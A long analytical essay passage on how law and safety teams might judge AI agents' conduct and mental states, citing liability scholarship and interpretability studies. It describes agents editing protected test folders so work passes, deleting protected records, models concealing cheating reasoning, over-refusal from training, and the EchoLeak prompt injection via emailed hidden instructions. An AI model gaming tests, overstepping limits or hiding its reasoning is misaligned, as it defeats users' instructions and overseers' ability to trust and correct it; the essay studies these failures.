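Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should apply an objective standard to every AI program, whether or not it plans ahead. In their view, courts should stop looking for intentions in software and ask instead how it behaves and how carefully people build and use it.

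Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Many areas of law, including criminal law, copyright and free speech, make liability depend on intention. A company that gives a job to software might therefore escape liability that it would have faced if an employee had caused the same harm. To close this gap, Ayres and Balkin borrow from the law on employers and other principals, who answer for what their agents do on their behalf. They compare an AI program to an agent that creates risks but has no intentions, and conclude that the law should hold its behaviour to an external standard. The people who design, deploy and use the program should answer for any failure to meet that standard. In general, they argue, replacing a person with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

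Ashton's spoofing bank falls into the same gap. He would close it by defining intent for algorithms, so the gap alone doesn't justify courts giving up on mental states. Ayres and Balkin find a further reason in the purpose of mental-state requirements. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant understood that he was putting people in fear. Justice Kagan explained that speakers who worry about crossing the line by accident will censor their own lawful speech. Requiring a culpable mental state protects them, though it lets some harmful speech go unpunished. Software has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

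This step is less secure for trained agents than it looks. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that models can learn to refuse too much when developers reward them for refusing harmful requests. A developer who penalised every altered test folder, however the change came about, might likewise teach an agent to avoid ordinary tools. Users would then get less useful work from the agent, even though the penalty had not deprived it of liberty.

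### Strict liability, reasonable care and presumed intent

"Objective standard" covers several rules that can lead to different results. In a short version of their essay for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Ayres and Balkin mention three: strict liability, a duty of reasonable care, and a presumption that actors intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

Strict liability is the simplest of the three. Ayres and Balkin cite a Senate bill of December 2023 that would have replaced the guilty-knowledge requirement for certain securities violations involving AI with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. That exception brings the bill close to a standard of reasonable care. Pure strict liability works only when the act is wrong in itself, and Ashton's why-crimes lack such an act.

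Ayres and Balkin would use a standard of reasonable care wherever the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and the model invents several. A human author would be liable to a public figure only if they knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. For the model, a court would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering outputs, testing for risks and fixing problems. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a product with a defective design and reject the comparison with a reckless journalist. They still consider the mental states of the humans involved. A user who prompts a model to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, has the culpable state of mind that libel law requires.

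The presumption of intent is the weakest of the three proposals. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule from tort law, under which someone who knows that a result is substantially certain is treated as having wanted it. But the presumption covers "foreseeable" consequences, a much larger class that includes results the actor never thought of. Like the jury instruction that Simons criticized in *Commonwealth v. Woodward*, it uses the language of intent for a test of negligence. The blog version adds the qualifier "given the state of their knowledge", which would narrow the presumption but require a court to find out what the program knew. An objective standard is supposed to avoid that inquiry.

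The rules give different results in the test-folder case. Under strict liability, every altered folder is a breach, even if the cause was a bug that nobody could have foreseen. The bug would not be a breach under a care standard applied to the agent's conduct, or under the presumption of intent. Under either of these, the deliberate edit, the formatting tool and the clean-up script would probably all be breaches, unless the agent had a good reason to take the risk. But the presumption would also record an agent that never considered the script's effects as having intended them. This fiction may be harmless in a court that only has to decide who pays, but it would give a safety team false data about how its agents fail.

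### A careful person or a comparable machine

Courts usually measure care against a hypothetical reasonable person and make few allowances for a defendant's limitations. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, the defence argued that a man of below-average intelligence should only have to be as careful as someone like himself. The court held him to ordinary prudence. Oliver Wendell Holmes later explained that the accidents of a man born "hasty and awkward" trouble his neighbours no less than accidents caused by guilty neglect. By the same reasoning, it would be no defence that Ashton's drone has no concept of a skyscraper, because a reasonable pilot would have seen the building.

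In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) applies this tradition to machines, with self-driving cars as his main example. As he reads American law, suppliers are probably strictly liable when a computer injures someone, whereas a person who causes the same injury is usually liable only for negligence. He thinks this difference discourages the adoption of safer technology. Abbott would have courts judge a program by the negligence standard too, once its supplier has shown that it is safer than a reasonable person at a job people could do. Courts would look at what the computer did and ignore its design and what it was "thinking", since neither makes a difference to the victim. The supplier would still pay damages, because computers own nothing and the threat of liability doesn't influence them.

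Abbott would eventually replace the reasonable person with a reasonable computer and apply the new standard to humans as well. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a child who has run into the road 150 feet ahead. If the automated version of the same car stops in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. This would apply only where an automated alternative was available and affordable. Courts would also compare machines, for example using the stopping times of self-driving Volvos to judge a self-driving Audi.

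The choice of benchmark could matter a great deal for coding agents. A jury might forgive a hurried human programmer for running the clean-up script without reading it. An agent can read the whole script in seconds, so a machine standard could be stricter. It could also be laxer if it followed industry custom, which Abbott suggests as a possible benchmark, along with the average technology and the safest technology. If most coding agents ran scripts without reading them, custom would excuse the one that did the damage. American courts have resisted that conclusion for human trades. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radio receivers, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt an available precaution.

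Investigators can at least test what a comparable agent would have done by giving other agents the same task. Abbott expected this to be fairly easy because most software follows fixed rules. But language-model agents can act differently each time, so the test would produce a rate, such as 3 altered folders in 100 runs, and someone would have to decide which rates are reasonable.

Abbott's test and Ayres and Balkin's can also give different results for the same accident. If a developer carefully designed and tested an agent that then does something careless, the developer would be liable under Abbott's test but might not be under Ayres and Balkin's, which depends on the care taken by the people involved.

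### Tracing the fault to developers and deployers

Both tests assume that a court can find someone to hold responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this assumption because their makers cannot predict how the machines will behave, a problem he called the responsibility gap. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay describe a current form of this gap, in which companies use AI systems where no individual plausibly intended the act that caused the trouble.

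*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example of how the gap could arise. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a general and apparently lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

Sometimes a person is held liable, but not necessarily the one with the most control. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors concluded that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, since federal investigators had found that the driver was distracted and failed to monitor the road. Still, Mukherjee and Chang worry that liability will tend to fall on whoever was closest to the accident.

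Legal scholars disagree about how well existing liability law can handle robots and AI agents. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that negligence and product liability are inadequate for robots whose actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, considers calls to overturn conventional liability ahistorical and unnecessary, and proposes that courts streamline findings of fault by letting "the robot speak for itself". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks tort law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

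Much of this disagreement is about how specific the foresight has to be. Anyone who has tested coding agents can predict that some of them will alter files they were told to leave alone. A developer can take precautions based on that general prediction, even though no developer could predict that its agent would run a particular script on a particular project.

Operational Agency is Mukherjee and Chang's method for connecting an AI system's conduct with human fault. It uses three kinds of evidence:

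- Goal-directedness is evidence of intent. Investigators examine the reward function, other stated objectives and the data used to fine-tune the system. A reward for getting round copyright protection would suggest that the developer intended infringement, whereas a goal of maximising user engagement at all costs might suggest recklessness or negligence.
- Predictive processing is evidence of foresight. If the system's own logs contained warnings or risk scores for the harm, its developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.
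- Safety architecture is evidence of care. Investigators ask whether the developer built in reasonable safeguards.

A causal graph then links the system to its developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, so that a court can divide the responsibility among them.

Mukherjee and Chang judge safeguards by Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is a breach of care if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of altering a protected folder on each task, and the average loss is $400. The expected loss per task is $0.40, so a user could reasonably leave the folder unlocked if locking it would take a dollar's worth of time. But if the developer could protect a million tasks with a one-time expense of $50,000, it would prevent an expected loss of $400,000, and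 leaving out the protection would be careless. Ashton found that repetition made it hard to say whether an agent's individual decisions were reasonable. This is less of a problem when judging whether the developer should have added a safeguard.

Operational Agency looks for intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence in the people behind the system, using the system as evidence, so it does not really ignore mental states. Such inferences are least reliable in cases of specification gaming. Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI's goal-directedness as the encoded will of its creators, but the creators of the boat-racing game did not want their boat to go round in circles. The reward function shows what they chose to reward, and the boat's behaviour is mainly evidence that they chose badly. The evidence of foresight has a similar weakness. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers should answer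 for risks reflected in their training data, but leave the limits of this principle to the courts. Since a large language model's training data covers much of the internet, a broad version would treat its developer as having foreseen nearly every risk.

Gervais and Nay also trace AI conduct to human principals, but they think Ayres and Balkin are too quick to dismiss machine intent. In their view, the law uses intent to allocate responsibility and has never used it simply to describe what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that it was a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional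 for a particular purpose.

The two positions are closer than this criticism suggests, since Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intent to AI programs. They differ over evidence. Ayres and Balkin's presumption applies to AI programs in general, while Gervais and Nay are interested in how a system behaves, and tested experimentally whether agents keep pursuing an objective after repeated failures.

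### Counting violations and investigating causes

A safety team can judge agents by their conduct without waiting for lawyers to settle how mental states apply to AI. It writes rules whose violations appear in a log, counts the violations and tracks the rate. To check whether the test folder was changed, a program can record a digital fingerprint of every file before the run and compare it with the fingerprint afterwards. The check is easy to run, and anyone who repeats it on the same files will get the same result.

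A count based on files is also hard to game, because an agent can't change it by writing an innocent-sounding explanation or chain of thought. Grading agents by their stated reasons would be riskier. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and co-authors, which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it.

An agent could still defeat the purpose of the rule without adding to the count. It might leave the test folder alone and change a setting elsewhere so that the failing test never runs. The team would then need another rule, and would probably discover this only by looking at how the agent got its result.

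Counting also leaves open why a violation happened. A team can investigate that without deciding whether anyone deserves blame, and Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for doing so. They draw on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistakes. For AI agents, they divide the causes into three groups:

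- System factors come from development and design. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

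Several causes can contribute to the same incident, and each may suggest a different fix. If a malicious web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the developer can improve the filter on incoming text or block the agent from known dangerous sites.

Investigators need good records to tell the causes apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the exact model version and settings and complete logs of inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, so investigators can reconstruct the incident. Public incident databases generally lack this material because they depend on news articles and voluntary reports. Even developers may not keep it for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some customers to store nothing.

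### The same label for five different runs

If a team counts only conduct, all five versions of the test-folder case get the same label, "test folder changed". That label is enough to compare two agents, notice that an update has made things worse, or decide whether the user should get a refund, but it doesn't help much in choosing a repair.

The agent that edited the tests to make them pass may need training that rewards honest reports of failure. In the formatting run, the developer could set the tool to skip the folder, or make clear that the user's instruction covers side effects as well as direct edits. The agent that noted the risk of the clean-up script and ran it anyway needs a reason to stop and check, such as a required trial run. A scaffold that displayed the script's opening lines might be enough for the agent that never considered the risk, but it would do little for the one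 that had already noted it.

A defender of the conduct view could answer that the developer should lock the folder, which would stop all of these changes without diagnosing their cause. This is a good answer for accidents, because a formatting tool that cannot write to a file will report an error or move on. But an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles may find another route, so the developer has to know something about the cause to judge how far to trust the lock.

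Another reply is that investigators can find causes without using mental-state terms. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a supporting example from October 2023, when a self-driving car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. The sensors had detected and tracked her, but the software misclassified the collision and did not register that she was trapped under the car, so it carried out its standard manoeuvre. This explanation shows that the software's handling of collisions needs repair, and calling the car negligent would add nothing to it.

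The reply works less well for agents that receive instructions and may or may not follow them. Ezell and colleagues say that "cognitive error" is only an analytic category and implies no human-like mental state. Yet they have to draw some familiar distinctions when they apply it to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. They suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the malicious commands from the user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These explanations differ in roughly the way negligence differs from knowledge. The fix also depends on which is right, since better detection of malicious commands would not help much if Copilot had already detected them.

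Investigators can drop the legal words, but they still need some of the distinctions behind them. Avoiding the words helps because calling an agent "negligent" encourages people to argue about blame and to focus on the agent, when the cause may be a bad tool or a vague instruction. Many developers will probably use such words anyway, as Anthropic does with "reckless".

Classifying violations by type of error can also hide a difference that the legal terms would preserve. Ezell and colleagues count prioritizing the wrong goal as a poor decision, as when an agent puts a user's request ahead of the developer's instructions. That category would include both an agent that edits the tests because it gives too much weight to finishing the job and one engaged in strategic circumvention. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs that would help an investigator tell the two apart, but they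 caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

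## The objection that the categories assume a single unified mind

Better logs help an investigator only if they contain a single answer. The Code's definitions refer throughout to "the actor", and they assume that this actor has one set of beliefs available to all its decisions and that there is one answer to what it was trying to do. If a man deletes a folder he knows is protected, a court working on this assumption treats that knowledge as available to him when he chose to delete it.

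Someone who doubts that an agent has a unified mind can accept that it has beliefs and aims, perhaps too many of them, and object that the grades give no way of choosing between them. Suppose that in the test-folder case the agent's internal activity encodes the user's prohibition, its written plan never mentions it, and a second run of the same prompt leaves the folder alone. Whether "the agent" knew about the prohibition then depends on which of these the investigator examines. This objection differs from Ayres and Balkin's, which is that current AI agents lack intentions of the human kind.

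A language model could violate the assumption of a single unified mind in at least four ways. It may encode information that it does not use in its decision. Its written reasoning may not match its internal activity. It may be playing a character whose aims may differ from its own. And it may act differently each time it runs on the same prompt.

### Information that does not reach the decision

Researchers can often show that a model's internal activity contains a fact. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about cause and effect, sets a strict test for this. A simple readout of the model's internal state must recover the right answer, and the readout must flip when the researchers change the case so that the opposite answer is right. Comparable control readouts must do no better than chance. A model can pass this test and still give the wrong yes-or-no answer.

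*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses the difference as a ratio. The available information is how much the model's internal state reveals about the correct answer, and the used information is how much its output reveals:

routing efficiency = used information ÷ available information

Suppose half of all folders are protected, and an agent's internal state shows with certainty whether a given folder is protected, which is one bit of information. If the agent's choice of command reveals only a fifth of that bit, its routing efficiency is 0.2. Similarly, a driver might know that a road is closed and still turn into it out of habit.

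A model can leave a large share of its internal information unused when it answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical cases. A classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts these figures and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. The model evidently left information unused, but the subtraction doesn't show how much, because the first figure measures ranking and the second measures detection.

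In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in a maze where they knew the right move at every step. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

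They also measured a "belief-action gap" over 3,194 decisions. They estimated where the model believed it was and which positions it preferred from its internal activity and past moves. The gap is the expected value, by those estimates, that the model gave up by making its actual move instead of the best one. If the best move is left, with an expected value of 2.0, and the model moves up, with an expected value of 1.4, the gap is 0.6. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

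These averages depend on a shaky estimate of the model's preferences. The inferred preferences predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in the researchers' estimate.

The difficulty for graders is deciding whether information that a model encodes but doesn't use counts as awareness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a philosophical paper, proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, including that it guides what the model writes. By that standard, an agent that encoded the danger of the clean-up script but didn't use that information had no belief about the danger and was negligent at most. If encoding alone were enough, the agent could have been reckless.

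*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers whether researchers are reading one representation while another controls the action. It argues that the accurate estimate was still present in a form the model could easily read, so the model failed to turn it into good actions. That is a reasonable explanation of poor play, but it doesn't establish knowledge in the Code's sense. Sarch's arsonist knows that someone is inside the building, and that knowledge could have stopped him even though it didn't. Nobody has shown that information which never reached the model's decision could have changed what the model did.

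### Choices that settle before the text does

Reading an agent's chain of thought may not solve these problems for an investigator, because a model can keep weighing its options in writing after its choice has, in effect, settled. To test when the choice settles, Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to pick a direction, and recorded which one it chose. At the median, the choice stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text also contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in all but one of these the choice had settled before the commitment appeared. The median lead was 523 tokens, or several hundred words.

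Another of their experiments indicates that the reasoning text influences the model's choice and isn't just a story made up afterwards. When they transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text. Direct edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. However, the passage that reads like the moment of decision usually comes too late to be that moment.

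Suppose a coding agent settles on editing the tests, writes "the user told me not to touch this folder" 300 tokens later, and then edits them. A reviewer would probably call this open defiance. The agent may well have had "knowledge" in the Code's sense, because it wrote down the restriction before it acted. Strategic circumvention is harder to establish, because the restriction must have helped select the action, and the agent had already settled on the action when it wrote the restriction down. It may have encoded the restriction earlier without writing it, but we can't tell from the transcript.

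The direction the model favoured changed six times on average before it settled. For much of the run, the agent had no stable purpose. Hesitation is easy enough to handle in human law, because a man who hesitates and then shoots has the purpose he ended up with.

These results all come from one fairly small model in a maze, and forcing an early answer may produce a preference that the model would not otherwise have had. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes it as well documented that a model can give a plausible account of itself that has no causal connection to its internal computation.

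### The character and the model

Even a transcript that accurately reflects the computation may describe the aims of a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that this is usually the case. In their account, a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and doing that well requires simulating the people who wrote the text or appear in it. Further training refines one character, the helpful "Assistant", with whom users mostly interact. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes them to a character in a novel.

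On this theory, "the actor" could be either the model or the Assistant, the character it plays. How much the difference matters depends on whether the model has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. On the "operating system" view, the model is a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and the only aims are the Assistant's. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant for reasons nobody can discern. They leave open how much agency, if any, exists outside the character.

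In one example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and supplied the opening words of its private reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. They think the model was filling in a likely secret for an AI character, and making paperclips is the standard one in stories of AI takeover. A reviewer who saw the sentence in a log could mistake it for a confession.

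Other experiments suggest that the character and the model both shape the same choice. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds and compared what a model did when playing a character with what it did without the character. In about three-quarters of 3,846 decisions, the model's default choice was already acceptable for the character. When the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. An aim can therefore belong to the character while the model determines how far the character goes to achieve it.

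A model's knowledge can also pass to the characters it plays. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) placed characters in scenes with something they could not perceive or understand, such as a private message or a remark in a foreign language. The characters often used the hidden content anyway. The net rate was 60.7 percentage points even among replies where the model had correctly answered a check on what the character had access to.

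The boundary can also shift. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human role when told to, but admitted to being a language model if asked directly. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it away from the Assistant character, and it could then deny being a language model.

A functional definition of purpose can answer much of this objection. An actor who plays a thief and leaves the theatre with a spectator's handbag has taken a real handbag, and he can't defend himself by saying that his character wanted it. If the operating system view is right, a model has no aims beyond those of the character it plays. The only aim to grade is then the one that selects the commands, and it makes little difference whether the investigator calls it the character's or the model's. If the masked shoggoth view is right, an investigator who grades the Assistant's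 stated aims is grading the wrong agent. The investigator can still use Ashton's question, whether the agent would have acted differently if the action could not have produced the result, because it doesn't rely on what the character writes.

### The same prompt, run again

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent can edit the tests in one run and honestly report failure in the next. Suppose it edits them in 12 runs out of 100. The Code judges each act by the state of mind behind it, so none of the 12 poses a special difficulty, and the other 88 are no defence. But a developer can only change the model, not a single run, and it isn't obvious whether a model that edits the tests 12% of the time "aims" to pass them by any means available.

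Introducing its study *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic asks whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. The other 88 runs help distinguish these possibilities. The 12 edits look like part of a pattern if the agent spends many of those runs looking for different ways to make the tests pass dishonestly, and more like noise if it does nothing of the kind.

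Different actions need not come from different beliefs, either. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a simple model in which the chance of a yes-or-no action depends on a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1:

logit(probability of acting) = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a moves the threshold for acting, and b sets how closely the action follows the belief. Two agents with z = 0.6 and a = 0 hold the same belief, but if the first has b = 1 and the second has b = 5, the first is noisier and acts in 60% of runs, while the second acts in about 88%. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting at a sharp threshold, while weaker ones follow their inferred beliefs only loosely.

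Agreement between runs can be misleading too. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) added distracting context to 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes conversations in which models came to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the models in that study, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. Still, a coding agent that recites the test-folder rule correctly 30 times out of 30 has only shown that it can do so in that context. It might fail to recall the rule halfway through a long job.

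### How much unity there is to find

Papers also disagree about whether any of these states counts as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that language models may have internal states that represent the world, but points out that not all such states are beliefs, even in minds that have beliefs. A false belief is a mistake, but someone who imagines a fire, or supposes one for the sake of argument, also represents a fire and makes no mistake if there isn't one. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a less demanding standard, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By that standard, the agent that recites the rule believes it, regardless of what it does to the folder.

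Smolin and Wilder take a third approach, based on how well beliefs predict behaviour. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are what one would predict of a rational system that had them. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, for example by telling the model to act if the chance was above 33%, or by offering a bet at the equivalent odds of 2:1. Smolin and Wilder then inferred one degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

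For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, which fits with *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which found that larger models pass more checks on the consistency of their beliefs.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, on which a language model is just a collection of unrelated responses. But the experiment covered a narrow case, since each prompt concerned a single yes-or-no question and included the relevant facts. A coding agent may need to connect a rule it read an hour ago with a file it has just opened. The experiment also tested unity of belief but not unity of aim. An agent could be consistent about whether a folder is protected and still have no settled view about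 whether respecting that protection matters more than passing the tests.

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single run of it. They let a model reason for a while, then copied it and questioned the copies separately. Because the beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, they conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to an individual run rather than to the underlying model. The run is normally the better choice for grading a violation, since it is what acted, but a developer deciding whether to retrain needs to know about the model.

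### People have divided minds too

The obvious reply is that people aren't unified either, and courts convict them anyway. Smolin and Wilder note that humans show all the contradictions people hold against language models. They change their answers when someone rewords a question, act against their stated beliefs, and give probabilities that don't add up. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that a certain street in Princeton ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Philosophers call a mind like this fragmented. It stores beliefs in separate groups that guide different actions, so a contradiction can last for years if nothing brings the groups together. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar allowance for AI, on the ground that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are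 not fully consistent as probabilities.

Courts can apply these categories partly because they have ways to avoid assuming a fully unified mind. The simplest is to require that the mental state be linked to the act, which excludes whatever the defendant believed in other moods or at other times. This requirement applies fairly well to AI.

Dormant knowledge is harder to classify. A man may know that his gun is loaded without thinking of it as he waves the gun about. As Simons observed, the Code leaves it uncertain whether recklessness includes what a person could have recalled with a moment's thought. Jurors can judge what the person would have recalled, because their own memories work in the same way. If a language model answers a separate question correctly, that shows it can produce the fact, but not that it could have done so during the run that caused the damage. An investigator could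 test this by restarting the run and adding a neutral reminder, such as "check which files this script changes". If the agent then stops, it could recover and use the information with only a prompt.

The Code's rule on deliberate ignorance, which treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, requires a more unified mind than it first appears to. The same person has to suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. If an agent's internal activity encodes a suspicion that plays no part in its decision to skip the check, the agent has failed to check, but not in order to avoid the truth.

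The nearest human parallel to a model with several characters is dissociative identity disorder, in which a person appears to have more than one personality. Some courts ask whether the personality in control at the time understood what it was doing, while others give weight to what the dominant personality knew. Applied to a model, the first approach would classify the violation by the mental state of the character that issued the commands. Under either approach, the whole person serves any sentence, and retraining similarly changes the one model that produces all the characters.

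The presumption that makes these tools workable doesn't carry over to AI agents. If a man says on Monday that a gun is loaded and points it at someone on Tuesday, jurors will assume that he still knew, and it is up to him to raise a doubt. Their assumption is justified because severe fragmentation is unusual in people. A new run of a language model has no memory of an earlier conversation unless someone supplies it, and even within one run the model may encode a fact that never affects what it does. The comparison with people therefore shows that the categories can tolerate some disunity, but not that an investigator may presume unity in an AI agent as a court does in a person.

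Another argument is that the grades fit human wrongdoing less well than lawyers suppose. People who exploit a community often tell themselves that what they are doing is justified, and their mixture of self-deception, carelessness and sincere good intentions is neither malice nor mere negligence. On this view, a community should defend itself against patterns of harm and treat the culprit's intentions as secondary.

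The Code doesn't require malice, which partly answers the objection. A company director who signs accounts he knows to be false acts knowingly, even if he has convinced himself it's for a good cause. Motive also still guides the response. Suppose a racing cyclist accepts a drink from a rider on another team and throws the bottle into a ditch. If he is trying to gain an advantage, his team may want to drop him, but if he has misunderstood the sport's etiquette, someone can explain it to him.

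Explaining a mistake to the person who made it also helps show whether it was honest. If the mistake stops after correction, it was probably honest. If it keeps recurring in ways that benefit the person, it probably wasn't, even if the person believes it was. This test suits AI agents because it depends on how behaviour responds to correction and doesn't assume a unified mind. A single correction isn't conclusive, since some loophole exploits persisted after Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' instruction, but varying the correction would help. If a more prominent instruction stops the exploits, inattention is the likelier explanation. If the agent switches to loopholes that the instruction doesn't mention, it probably understood the instruction.

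### Three agents and one archive

AI agents increasingly work in groups, which nobody expects to have a single mind. Campedelli (2025) argues in *A Criminology of Machines* that criminologists should study such groups because interacting agents can produce unlawful outcomes without direct human intervention, through patterns of behaviour that no one programmed.

In an invented case, a company has three agents tidying its storage. The company tells the first, which plans the work, that nobody may delete records under legal hold, meaning records the company must keep for a lawsuit. The second, which catalogues the files, finds that archive 14 is under legal hold but has never seen the rule. The third, which frees up space, has neither piece of information and deletes archive 14.

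No single agent knowingly destroyed protected records. The third deleted the archive on purpose but did not know that it contained protected records. It may have been negligent if a careful agent would have checked first. The first and second agents deleted nothing, but either might be at fault for not passing on what it knew if it had reason to think that someone else needed the information.

Courts have faced the same problem with companies. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) distinguishes two ways courts attribute knowledge to a company. Under the identification doctrine, the company knows what its directing mind knows. If the planning agent counts as the directing mind, the group knew the rule but didn't know that archive 14 was covered. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees know, so the group knew both.

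The leading American example of the second doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes 1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 visits to the same branch, James McDonough handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and left with the cash in a single bundle. The bank filed no reports until after it had received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank of wilfully failing to report all 31 withdrawals, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. The jury acquitted two former head tellers charged with aiding the failure.

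According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a company can violate such a duty wilfully through the collective knowledge of its employees or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, if one employee knows about the withdrawals and another knows that the law requires a report, the bank knows both things, even if the two employees have never spoken. Otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure no single employee learned enough to be guilty.

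Critics object that this creates a guilty mind that nobody had. In the archive case, no agent could have thought "this archive is protected and I am deleting it", so no agent could have held back for that reason. The failure was in communication, which looks like negligence, but adding up the facts reclassifies it as knowledge. The alternative ground, organisational indifference, is easier to defend because it identifies something the company did wrong. It also resembles recklessness more than knowledge.

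Purpose is even harder to combine across agents than knowledge. The planner knew the rule, the cataloguer knew the fact and the third agent wanted more space, but together these do not amount to an aim of destroying evidence. They do not amount to strategic circumvention either, because the only agent that chose the deletion was unaware of any restriction. If the planner had known both the rule and the fact, and had given the job to the third agent precisely because it was ignorant, the planner would have had the culpable state of mind on its own. There would then be no need to combine mental states, because the Code already covers a person who uses an innocent person to commit an offence.

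Perrier offers a way to limit the doctrine by measuring how easily the organisation could have put the facts together. Roughly, each way of establishing a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

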